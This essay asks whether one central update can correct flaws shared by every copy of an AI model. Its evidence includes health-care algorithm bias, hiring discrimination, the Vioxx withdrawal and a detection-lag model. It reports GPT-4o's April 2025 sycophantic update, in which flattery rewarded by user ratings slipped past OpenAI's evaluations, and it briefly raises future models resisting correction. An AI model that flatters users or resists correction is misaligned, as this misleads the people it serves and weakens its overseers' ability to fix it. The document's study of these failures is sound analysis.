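# Fixing every AI instance at once as an answer to errors repeated at scale

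## The claim that one update can correct every copy

Companies that offer an AI model to the public run many copies of it at once. A copy, or instance, is one running session or installation of the model. While one copy answers a question about a medicine, thousands of others draft letters, sort job applications or write software. Copies of the same version behave very much alike, so if the model tends to give dangerous advice when people word a question in a certain way, or to rank one group of applicants below another with equal records, every copy has that tendency. A biased hiring model can therefore harm applicants to every firm that uses it, while a hiring manager with the same bias harms applicants to one firm.

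Optimists see an advantage in copies sharing the same flaw. Once the developer knows about it, they argue, one change can remove it from every copy, which nobody can do with a population of people. The flaws that matter most here are moral and safety failures, such as unfair treatment, harmful advice and unauthorised actions. Whether the argument holds for these failures depends on a series of practical steps, from noticing the flaw to correcting the last copy that still has it.

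### Why copies share their errors

A model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers learned in training. Copies of one version have identical weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in a comment reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2024) that every server loads the same model file from a frozen original, that the file never changes once loaded, and that the software around it is the same everywhere. Copies often also share a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A careless line in those instructions affects every conversation that begins with them. Many commercial models run as a central service on machines that the developer controls or rents, so their copies also share the surrounding filters and settings.

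Copies of a model with identical weights still give different answers, because most services add some randomness to the choice of words and each copy sees a different conversation. The copies have in common a failure rate (the share of decisions in which a given flaw appears) and a tendency to fail on the same cases. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured that tendency in forecasting. Agents running on the same model answered 50 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at about 0.68, where 0 would mean that they failed independently and 1 that they always failed together. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model.

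A standard formula uses such a correlation, ρ, to calculate how many independent forecasters N correlated ones are equivalent to: N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Ten copies of the Mistral model are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.833), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. Across the model families, the figure was about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. The correlation could be higher or lower in tasks other than forecasting, such as moral judgement, but asking a second copy is a poor way to catch the first one's mistake.

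A central fix is one change, such as new weights, a new system prompt or a new filter, that the developer makes and that is meant to correct every copy. Replacing a file that all the servers use changes how they all behave, so a repair can spread the same way the error did. But an update that removes one flaw may cause a regression, in which something that worked before the update fails after it, and the regression reaches the same copies as the repair. Developers have two ordinary defences. In a staged rollout, they release the update to a small share of users first and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. In a rollback, they return all or part of the service to an earlier version, which also brings back the old flaw.

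### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the optimistic reply runs as follows.

1. Someone can find the flaw. The test of this premise is how users, auditors and developers notice faults in ordinary use and, where a flaw is too rare for anyone to report, whether a deliberate search turns it up.
2. One change removes the flaw. The repair itself puts this to the test, and so does the later check for new faults that the repair has caused.
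3. The change reaches all copies. Distribution decides the matter. Some customers keep a pinned version, a fixed model version that they go on using after newer ones appear, and a developer who has published open weights for download no longer controls the copies at all.
4. Nobody can correct people this way. Here the test is a comparison with what courts, employers and professions actually achieve when they correct their members, which is slow work.

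Therefore a flaw that every copy shares is easier to end than a similar flaw spread over many people.

None of the four premises accounts for time, and much of the harm occurs before the repair is ready. Suppose that a model makes ten million decisions a day and that a flaw causes one bad decision in every 10,000, or 1,000 a day. Suppose also that the detection lag, the time from the flaw's first appearance in use to the developer's recognising it, is thirty days. By then the model has made 30,000 bad decisions, and the perfect repair of premise 2 undoes none of them. More follow while engineers prepare the repair, unless the developer restricts or withdraws the service, so stopping the harm is a separate task from repairing the flaw.

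The same invented case shows why the number of decisions a fix reaches matters as much as how well it works. Suppose the fix cuts the failure rate tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.001%, but only in copies that handle four-fifths of the decisions. The residual rate, meaning the failure rate across all copies after the fix, is then 0.8 × 0.001% + 0.2 × 0.01%, or 0.0028%. That is 280 bad decisions a day, 200 of them from copies that never received the update.

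### Mullainathan's essay

The best-known statement of this reply, Mullainathan's (2019) *New York Times* column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, predates today's chatbots and concerns simpler software. It compares two of his own studies. In the older one, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and gave a random half of them distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names drew 50% more calls for interviews. The newer study found that a computer program that helps to allocate health care in the United States also put Black people at a disadvantage.

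Mullainathan argued that bias is easier to find and fix in software than in people. After months of scraping advertisements, faxing applications and waiting by the telephone for the résumé study, he and Bertrand knew that employers discriminated on average, but not which firms were at fault. He and his colleagues could in effect test the health-care program on one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times. Software can also be updated, he wrote, but "the 'wetware' in our brains has so far proven much less pliable." By his account, training people out of implicit bias has modest effects at best, whereas his team and the program's manufacturer had each already built a prototype that would fix the program's bias.

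Mullainathan hedged this more than his title suggests. He wrote that fixing an algorithm takes care and has its pitfalls, though it looks much simpler than fixing people. He also said the benefits depend on "proper regulation", which the United States did not have. He wanted developers to store the data they use to build and test an algorithm, much as financial firms keep trading records, and he wanted a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. He therefore made premise 1, that people can find the flaw, conditional on someone keeping the records and someone competent having the right to examine them. He also did not expect better algorithms to cure the structural bias of the society around them.

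### The risk score that predicted cost

The health-care case is the optimists' best example, and its published figures are often quoted without their qualifications. Many American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the systems use a commercial risk score to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers, Mullainathan and colleagues studied one such score at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, October 2019). Their sample held 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward automatically, and a score above the 55th sent the case to the patient's doctor for consideration.

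The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what a patient would cost the following year. It predicted cost accurately. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But predicted cost was used as a measure of illness, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably include barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. The scores therefore understated how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

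The score would have passed a test against its official target. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations that Mullainathan co-wrote, later warned more generally that no basic automated check reveals that an algorithm has the wrong target, because a person must first say what the right target is. This qualifies the point in Mullainathan's essay about how easy the bias was to discover, since running the queries was easy once somebody had thought to compare the scores with illness.

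Access also mattered. Obermeyer and colleagues said that companies usually keep such algorithms proprietary, so independent researchers have to study them from outside. Obermeyer's team had the inputs, the target and the patients' later health in one dataset, an opportunity they called rare.

Human review does not automatically correct a shared algorithm's errors, and in this case it did little to help. Doctors made the enrolment decisions for most patients whom the score flagged, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Random enrolment at the same rates within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the sickest patients within each band, judged by predicted chronic conditions, would have given 26.9%.

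### What the correction achieved, and for whom

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect of a score with no racial difference in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the gap, but no repaired product had achieved it.

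The other set comes from an actual repair, tested on the manufacturer's data. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the target, from future cost to an index combining cost with health, and kept the existing data and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence for premise 2, because one well-chosen change removed most of the flaw without any new statistical method. However, 16% of the measured bias remained, and the researchers presented the change as a first step.

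However, the score was unusually easy to correct because it had one output and one explicit target, and the error was in the target. A language model that treats people unfairly in some conversations has no comparable single line to rewrite.

The number of people who stood to gain is easy to overstate. The *Science* paper's figure of roughly 200 million Americans a year is an industry estimate for the whole class of risk-prediction tools. Mullainathan put the figure for the single algorithm at roughly 100 million. The paper does not name the manufacturer, but Senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum disputed the study's conclusions at the time, calling them "misleading" and arguing that health systems use much more than cost to select patients.

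Later evidence suggests that the correction reached, at best, only some users of the score. The 2019 paper described only a plan to include the improvements in a future round of development, and Mullainathan mentioned a free service, with "many takers", for health systems that wanted a new algorithm. By 2021 the *Playbook* was telling each organisation to make its own inventory of algorithms, often with no central list to start from, then to screen them and retrain or suspend the biased ones. Obermeyer's written testimony to a Senate committee in February 2024, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, stated that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He was referring to cost-predicting scores in general and did not say whether the corrected product was among the biased algorithms still in use.

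That distinction matters for premise 3 because one manufacturer could update its own score but not an assumption that its whole industry shared. Several vendors, non-profit hospitals and public agencies had built separate algorithms around the same choice of target, and a professional evaluation of the ten most widely used ones had graded them on how well they predicted cost. More than four years after the celebrated discovery of the error, it still affected who got care, although a tested remedy existed.

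### Why an algorithm can be questioned

The essay rests on a more careful argument about evidence, made in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2020). The paper starts from the difficulty of proving discrimination when people make the decisions, since they explain their decisions after the fact and the explanations shift. An algorithm has to be specified far more precisely, because its builder must choose a target, a set of inputs and a body of training data. An investigator can question each of those choices separately and rerun the decision with one fact altered. Like the essay, the paper makes a conditional argument. Algorithms as people now apply them can raise the risk of discrimination, and they make it easier to detect only with the right changes to law and regulation. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), an earlier paper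 by the same four, states that these benefits "do not happen automatically".

Specificity helps with repair too. In the talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) described a simulation of bail decisions in New York. An algorithm that predicted risk could have cut crime by about a quarter with the jail population unchanged. With only that objective, it detained slightly more members of minorities than the judges did. When his team also required equal release rates for all races, nearly all of the reduction in crime remained. In a later interview for *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, in Communications of the ACM, he called such adjustable settings "knobs" and said that human decision-making has no equivalent.

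The contrast with people is only partial. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposed a single statistical method for detecting unjustified disparities in either kind of decision, regardless of intent. With good records, an auditor can therefore find a pattern of bias in a group of human decision-makers, but cannot put the same case to the same person a thousand times with one detail changed. Mullainathan contributed to the essay, the health-care study and both papers with Kleinberg, so these four sources belong to one research programme and are not independent evidence.

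### Who makes the argument about advanced AI

"AI is easy to control", by Pope and Belrose, defends the boldest version of this claim among writings on the risks of advanced AI. One argument for the claim is that a method that works on a model extends to all its copies at little extra expense, whereas a method that made one human reliably safe would have to be applied again to the next. Experiments are also easier, because a researcher can restore a model to its exact earlier state and try something else. A reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, grants for the sake of argument that control may have an easy technical solution, but remains pessimistic because developers compete and may fail to coordinate. A company in a race may delay applying even a cheap fix, which protects no one until it is applied.

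Developers also rely on correction, but they describe it more cautiously. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, the company writes that humanity can get some things about powerful AI wrong so long as it avoids "irrecoverable mistakes". Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, because current models may hold mistaken beliefs or have flawed values. Anthropic does not claim that every flaw will be found and removed. Its approach also depends on the model not resisting correction, a condition that did not arise in the health-care case because a hospital's risk score cannot resist being replaced. Anthropic's rule suggests that it is not sure the same will be true of every future model.

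### Monoculture, the opposing reading

Other researchers see the shared weights themselves as a danger. They use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers depending on one model, or on models with common parts. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user separately and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the failures coincide. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) foresaw the same applicant being rejected everywhere for the same arbitrary reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found signs that systems built from shared training data do concentrate their failures on the same individuals. A later update may spare future applicants, but those already rejected had no independent second opinion when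 they needed one. Errors may also be shared across companies, beyond the reach of any one company's update. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google erred in the same direction on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of that surely reflects questions that would have fooled any forecaster. But if moral errors overlap even half as much, a developer that repairs all its own copies will leave much the same flaw in its competitors' models.

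## How people are corrected, and how to compare

The fourth premise of the optimistic reply is that nobody can correct a population of people with one change. Mullainathan's contrast between software and brains depends on that premise. Researchers have rarely tested it in that form, but they have measured how fast some widespread human errors fade, and their measurements of hiring discrimination cover an unusually long period.

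### Twenty-five years of hiring experiments

Quillian and Hexel (2016) pointed out in *Trends and Patterns in Racial Discrimination in Hiring in America, 1974-2015* that complaints and lawsuits are a poor measure of discrimination because they capture only what victims notice. An applicant who never hears back seldom learns how the employer treated somebody else. Field experiments avoid this problem. Researchers send out fictitious applications, as Mullainathan and Bertrand did, or send matched testers of different races to apply in person. They then count who gets a callback, meaning an invitation to interview or a similar sign of interest.

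*Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined every available US field experiment on hiring discrimination against African Americans or Latinos. The 28 studies covered 55,842 applications for 26,326 positions. The trend analysis used the 24 studies since 1989, when the method had become more common and more careful. White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinos. The gap for African Americans did not change over 25 years. The gap for Latinos may have narrowed a little, but few experiments included them, and the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Persistence of Racial Discrimination in U.S. Hiring* calls that trend uncertain. Adjusting for education, gender, occupation, study method and the local labour market hardly changed the result.

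A later experiment's result almost exactly matched the earlier average. *Do black lives matter to employers* reports that in Boston and Philadelphia, before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, employers responded to 24.5% of White applicants and 17.9% of otherwise similar Black applicants, a ratio of 1.37.

Results from abroad are similar. In *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, Quillian and Lee (2022) combined 90 experiments with 174,079 applications from the United States, Canada and four European countries. They divided the majority's callback rate by the minority's and tracked that ratio over time. Across all the data, it rose by 0.01% a year, so a ratio of 1.5 would reach about 1.504 after 25 years. Controlling for differences between the studies raised the estimate to 0.37% a year, an increase that could be due to chance. Discrimination declined only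 in France, where White applicants still received 50% to 70% more callbacks than Black, Middle Eastern and North African applicants after 2010. Overall, discrimination against Middle Eastern and North African applicants increased after 2000.

This happened while governments were trying to prevent it. In 2000 the European Union adopted a directive that required member states to ban racial discrimination, and many large companies set up diversity programmes. A law is a kind of central change, but each employer has to apply it, and somebody has to catch those who do not. In Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023), Quillian says that progress is possible if governments enforce the law and hold employers accountable, for instance by making them publish the race or ethnicity of the people they hire.

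The flat trend does not prove that employers cannot change. Quillian and Lee note that discrimination in the United States fell in the 1960s and early 1970s, when anti-discrimination legislation arrived. Most of the experiments began after that. They also suggest that a political backlash may have cancelled out later gains. The experiments mostly measure callbacks for publicly advertised entry-level jobs, so they provide little evidence about promotion or hiring through personal contacts. Still, the trend gives no reason to expect a shared human bias to fade by itself within a few decades.

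### Retraining the people who decide

An organisation might try to change its decision-makers directly. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see how well that works. Implicit measures are scores on tasks meant to detect associations that people do not state openly, for example from how quickly they sort words and faces into categories. The paper used network meta-analysis, which ranks many procedures at once. This method can compare two procedures that no single study tested together, by using studies that tested each of them against the same alternatives.

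The procedures changed implicit scores, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. At 0.3, the average person who went through a procedure scores better than about 62% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the procedure had no effect. Procedures that linked concepts together, invoked goals or taxed people's mental resources worked best, but Forscher and colleagues found signs that even these effects were inflated. Behaviour barely changed, and the changes in implicit scores did not account for the changes in stated attitudes and behaviour that did occur.

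Most of the studies used one brief session and looked for short-term effects, so they are strong evidence against one-off bias training but don't show what years of supervision might do. They also covered automatic mental processes in general; WashU's *Change the bias, change the behavior* mentions weight loss as another hoped-for use. The same gap between score and conduct can appear when repairing a model, since a developer can improve its test results without improving what it does in use.

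### The seventeen-year figure

Medicine should correct itself faster, since doctors share published evidence, professional bodies and written guidelines. The usual estimate is that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) looked for the basis of this figure in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* and found 23 papers that were seldom comparable. Three estimates came to 17 years, but *How long does biomedical research take* later pointed out that they measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process. One of them added together results from separate studies of separate phases, and allowing for the variation in a single phase gives a range of 17 to 23 years. Only one of the 23 papers followed a finding all the way into practice. Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates may agree partly because longer delays are hard to trace in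 the surviving records.

The 17-year figure overstates how slowly doctors correct a known error. Much of that time goes into research, trials and publication, before anyone has established that there is a mistake to correct. Morris and colleagues add that some delay is necessary to ensure a new treatment is safe and works. Urgency also shortens the delay. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses why a vaccine might take 17 months.

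Narrower measurements are more useful here. One British study in the review found a median of eight years between the publication of research and its appearance in a clinical guideline, with delays ranging from zero to about 49 years. An American study of heart-attack treatment found that clot-dissolving drugs became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence would have supported it. For 25 years, doctors also made the shared error of giving lidocaine as a precaution, with no evidence that it was effective.

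### The withdrawal of Vioxx

One shared medical practice did end almost overnight. Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a COX-2 inhibitor, one of a class of painkillers expected to harm the stomach less than older anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). Doctors, deciding separately, gave these drugs to many patients who had little need of that protection. *Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure* cites a finding that 35% of the patients at lowest risk of side effects from NSAIDs received a COX-2 inhibitor in 2002, up from 12% in 1999. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* (Parkinson, Doljagore and colleagues, 2011) reports that Australia had about 250,000 users by 2004, even though its guidelines reserved the drugs for patients with particular risks.

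A trial published in 2000 found that patients taking rofecoxib were four times as likely to have a heart attack as patients taking naproxen, an older drug. A 2002 study of patient records found more coronary heart disease among people taking high doses of rofecoxib. Sales continued until the manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004.

*The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of admissions to two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006, suggests how much harm the delay in withdrawing rofecoxib may have done. In January 2000, eight months after the drug came on the market, heart attack admissions rose two standard deviations above the expected level. While rofecoxib and its rival celecoxib were both on sale, hospital stays for heart attacks were 18.5% higher, and the excess disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. Matching timing at two hospitals cannot establish the cause,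 although the trial of 2000 had also suggested a link. If the association is real, somebody could have detected the problem in January 2000, 56 months before the withdrawal.

The withdrawal worked quickly because pharmacies no longer had rofecoxib, so no doctor had to be persuaded to stop prescribing it. Most other COX-2 inhibitors stayed on sale at first while regulators relied on warnings, and responses varied by country. In Britain, about 80% of COX-2 users stopped within six months. In Germany, doctors at first prescribed more of the remaining COX-2 drugs, and cut back sharply only after further warnings and the withdrawal of a second drug, valdecoxib, in April 2005. In Australia, the regulator advised that the whole class carried increased heart risk. Dispensing of celecoxib rose, then fell markedly, while *Actions following adverse drug events* shows that use of another COX-2 inhibitor,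 meloxicam, grew over the following year.

Parkinson and colleagues followed 564 individual patients, all older Australian women who had taken rofecoxib in its last year on the market. Among the heaviest users, 163 had taken no other COX-2 inhibitor that year, and 130 of them had started one by the end of 2007, mostly within 100 days of rofecoxib's withdrawal. Some may have had good reason, since heavy users were more likely to have arthritis and probably had more persistent pain. But their doctors do not seem to have concluded that the whole class of drugs was unsafe.

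Cutting off supply stopped one drug everywhere, while advice about its close relatives had effects that varied from country to country. Premise 4 is too strong as stated. A company or regulator can correct a great many people at once if their error depends on something it controls, such as the supply of a drug. It has no such control over a hiring manager's judgement or a doctor's view of a class of drugs. A centrally run AI model has the advantage that its developer can change the judgement itself, by replacing the weights that produce it. Even so, nothing is corrected until whoever has control decides to use it, and with Vioxx that took almost four years from the first strong warning.

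### Failures before the alarm

How long a developer takes to act depends partly on how soon it learns of the flaw. The earlier invented case simply assumed a detection lag of thirty days. A simple model can derive the lag instead, from five quantities:

- V, the number of decisions a day across all copies;
- p, the failure rate;
- q, the chance that any one failure leads to a report that the developer recognises as a sign of the flaw;
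- k, the number of recognised reports the developer needs before it starts an investigation;
- D, the number of days from that point, the alarm, to the release of a repair.

The flaw causes Vp failures and Vpq recognised reports a day, so collecting k reports takes k/(Vpq) days. Multiplying that wait by Vp failures a day cancels V and p, leaving k/q failures before the alarm. The repair period adds VpD failures, for a total of k/q + VpD.

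In an illustrative case, the model makes a billion decisions a day and fails in one in a million, or 1,000 times a day. One failure in 1,000 leads to a recognised report, so the developer receives one a day. The developer waits for 20 reports before starting a repair, so the repair starts after 20 days and 20,000 failures. It takes five days, which adds 5,000 failures, for a total of 25,000.

Four-fifths of that harm occurs before the engineers start the repair, so a developer that prides itself on fast updates may be reducing the smaller part. Finishing the repair in one day instead of five would prevent 4,000 failures, while doubling the share of failures that lead to a recognised report would prevent 10,000.

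If the flaw is rarer, causing one failure in a billion decisions, and everything else stays the same, the model fails once a day and the developer gets a recognised report every 1,000 days. The twenty reports needed to raise the alarm take 20,000 days, or about 55 years. The alarm still comes after 20,000 failures, because that number doesn't depend on p. No developer will keep one version in service that long, though later versions may inherit the flaw. For flaws this rare, the premise that someone can find the flaw fails if it relies on complaints, and even estimating p requires other methods.

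The formula also helps explain why scattered human errors last. Suppose 10,000 employers share a bias that causes the same 1,000 bad decisions a day in total, and each employer acts only after 20 recognised reports about itself. Each employer makes one bad decision every ten days, so at the same reporting rate it would take 200,000 days, about 550 years, to receive 20 reports. A regulator that collected all the reports would have 20 within 20 days. Pooling reports speeds up detection for people as much as for machines, but the regulator would then have to get 10,000 employers to change.

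### Ten years of failures

After the alarm, the total number of failures depends mainly on how many the repair leaves. The partial fix from the earlier case removes 90% of failures on 80% of the traffic, which leaves 280 failures a day, 80 of them on updated traffic. Over ten years, the first 25 days contribute 25,000 failures and the remaining 3,625 days contribute 280 each, for a total of about 1.04 million.

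For comparison, a hypothetical human error also starts at 1,000 failures a day, and its rate halves every ten years. After t days the daily number is 1,000 × 2^(−t/3,650), which adds up to about 2.6 million failures over ten years. The table compares these totals with three others that use the same starting rate. All the totals are illustrative.

| What happens to the error | Failures in ten years |
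|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.65 million |
| It halves every ten years | 2.63 million |
| It continues for 64 months, as long as Vioxx was on sale, then stops | 1.95 million |
| After 25 days, a fix removes 90% of failures on 80% of traffic | 1.04 million |
| After 25 days, a fix removes every failure on all traffic | 25,000 |

On these numbers, even a mediocre central fix beats slow human improvement by a factor of about two and a half. If hiring discrimination is the right guide, the assumption of halving is too generous to people, because the American experiments suggest the first row. The assumption is too harsh where a central body can act, as the third row shows. A drug company that had withdrawn its product after one year would have done better than the mediocre fix.

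The effect of the central fix depends heavily on how much of the traffic it reaches. A fix of the same quality on all traffic would cut the ten-year total to 387,500, while a perfect fix on 80% of the traffic would leave it at 750,000. The comparison also changes with time. A human error that keeps halving drops below 280 failures a day after about 18 years, and its running total becomes the smaller of the two after about 50 years.

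That assumes the developer never tries again, which is harsh. The 280 remaining failures a day produce a recognised report every three or four days, so a developer that kept counting would have 20 new reports in about 71 days. A second repair as good as the first would cut the 80 failures a day on updated traffic to eight, but the other 200 would continue.

### Where the model breaks

Complaints about the flaw arrive mixed with unrelated ones. Suppose the flaw produces one complaint a day, and 100 unrelated complaints a day look much like it. Over T days, the unrelated complaints total about 100T, with a standard deviation of about 10√T if they arrive independently. The flaw adds T complaints. To stand out by three standard deviations, T must exceed 30√T, which takes 900 days. By then the flaw has caused 900,000 failures, and k has in effect risen from 20 to 900.

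The failure rate also no longer cancels out. If b is the number of unrelated complaints a day, the wait is 9b/(Vpq)² days, so a flaw half as common takes four times as long to show and does twice as much damage before it does. With Vioxx, the unrelated background was heart attacks, which are common in older people whatever painkiller they take, so a doctor who saw one more had little reason to suspect the prescription.

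Severe harm is usually found sooner, because people report it and developers take it seriously. If one failure in ten led to a recognised report and three reports were enough, developers would find the flaw after about 30 failures. The flaw that occurs once a day would then take a month to find instead of 55 years. But someone has to connect the harm with the model. A person whom a biased system turns down may suffer a serious loss and never know there was anything to report. As q approaches zero, k/q, the expected number of failures before the flaw is found, grows without limit. The field experiments found discrimination by comparing treatment across applicants, which no single applicant could do.

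The model also assumes that failures are independent, in which case the 20-day wait would typically vary by four or five days. But failures of a shared AI tend to cluster, because the same kind of request triggers them in every copy. If all 1,000 daily failures affect the customers of one firm, that firm may notice within hours, or it may keep quiet and keep q near zero. A flaw may also cause no failures until some event, such as a drug recall, prompts huge numbers of people to ask the same question. An AI that makes a billion decisions a day makes about seven million in ten minutes. If the event causes one in a thousand of those to fail, there will be about 7,000 failures before anyone has read the first complaint.

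## Noticing the flaw

In the hypothetical case of a flaw that occurred 1,000 times a day, four-fifths of the harm came before the developer knew anything was wrong. In practice, the length of that period depends on who is in a position to notice the flaw.

Users see far more of a model's output than any test team does, and they complain quickly about answers that are rude, garbled or absurd. They complain much less about answers that flatter them. Applicants whom a biased model rejects, like those in the hiring experiments, rarely know there is anything to complain about. Developers also run software over live traffic to flag troubling conversations or sudden changes in behaviour. The software can check far more conversations than staff could read, but it finds only the kinds of failure somebody thought to define, and when a failure is rare, most of the flags are false alarms.

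People outside the company fill some of the gaps. Researchers can compare thousands of decisions, as Obermeyer's team did with the health-care score, if someone gives them the records. Journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers start from individual stories, so they hear about a death or a spectacular blunder long before they hear about a small, steady disadvantage. Regulators can demand internal documents, but they often begin after someone else has reported a problem. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), for example, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, talked to OpenAI's chief executive about harm to children after a lawsuit had blamed ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide.

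Whether a flaw gets noticed depends largely on whether the people who receive the bad answers can tell they are bad. When a chatbot starts flattering everyone, millions of people see it, but if it goes along with the delusions of one user in a thousand, those users may be the least likely to report it.

### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous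 version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Noticing the flaw took about three days and fixing it took about two, in a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Of the human corrections described earlier, only the withdrawal of Vioxx took effect as fast, and it came after four years of warnings.

Yet the update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. The company had run offline evaluations, which score a new model's answers to prepared questions, in areas including mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had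 turned that work into a test for new versions.

OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with those of everyone else. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update, as people tend to like flattery. Training had also encouraged flattery, because one of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the A/B test relied on the same kind of ratings, it was unlikely to expose a flaw that training on them had helped to cause.

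Some of the expert staff who try out each model by hand thought this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because its test numbers were good. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it made no announcement and published release notes with too little detail, which gave users little help in spotting the change.

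People noticed a sudden difference that weekend. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and the rollback returned users to an earlier version of the model, which the company described as more balanced. If the model had flattered people at a constant, milder level since its launch, they would have had no earlier behavior to compare it with.

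### Three faults in one month

Anthropic took a month to release its first fix for a fault that began in August 2025, although recognising the fault did not require judging something as hard to define as flattery. It was one of three ordinary errors in the systems that run Claude. The weights did not change, and the answers became worse but not dangerous, so the episode is evidence about how quickly faults are fixed but offers little evidence about moral failures.

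According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, one of its models, began going to servers set up for much longer texts on 5 August. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the system distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults had appeared by then. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. The other could make a model drop the most probable next word from its options.

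| Fault | Began | First fix | Last fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April (system prompt) | About 29 April (end of rollback) |
| Claude requests going to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 18 September (Amazon Bedrock) |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 2 September |
| Claude losing its most probable word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) | 12 September (Opus 3) |

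Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the ordinary variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. The earlier arithmetic about background complaints predicts this kind of delay for a fault that affects few requests. It also predicts that a twentyfold rise in the failure rate should stand out 400 times sooner, and complaints did spike on 29 August. But Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with that day's workload change, which had looked standard.

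Anthropic's own tests did not help much, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still do well on a test that scores the finished task. The company's usual staged rollouts did not catch these faults either. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly ones that users have not sent in as feedback, so the people looking for the faults often could not see an example. Those rules protect users, but they also mean that faults take longer to detect.

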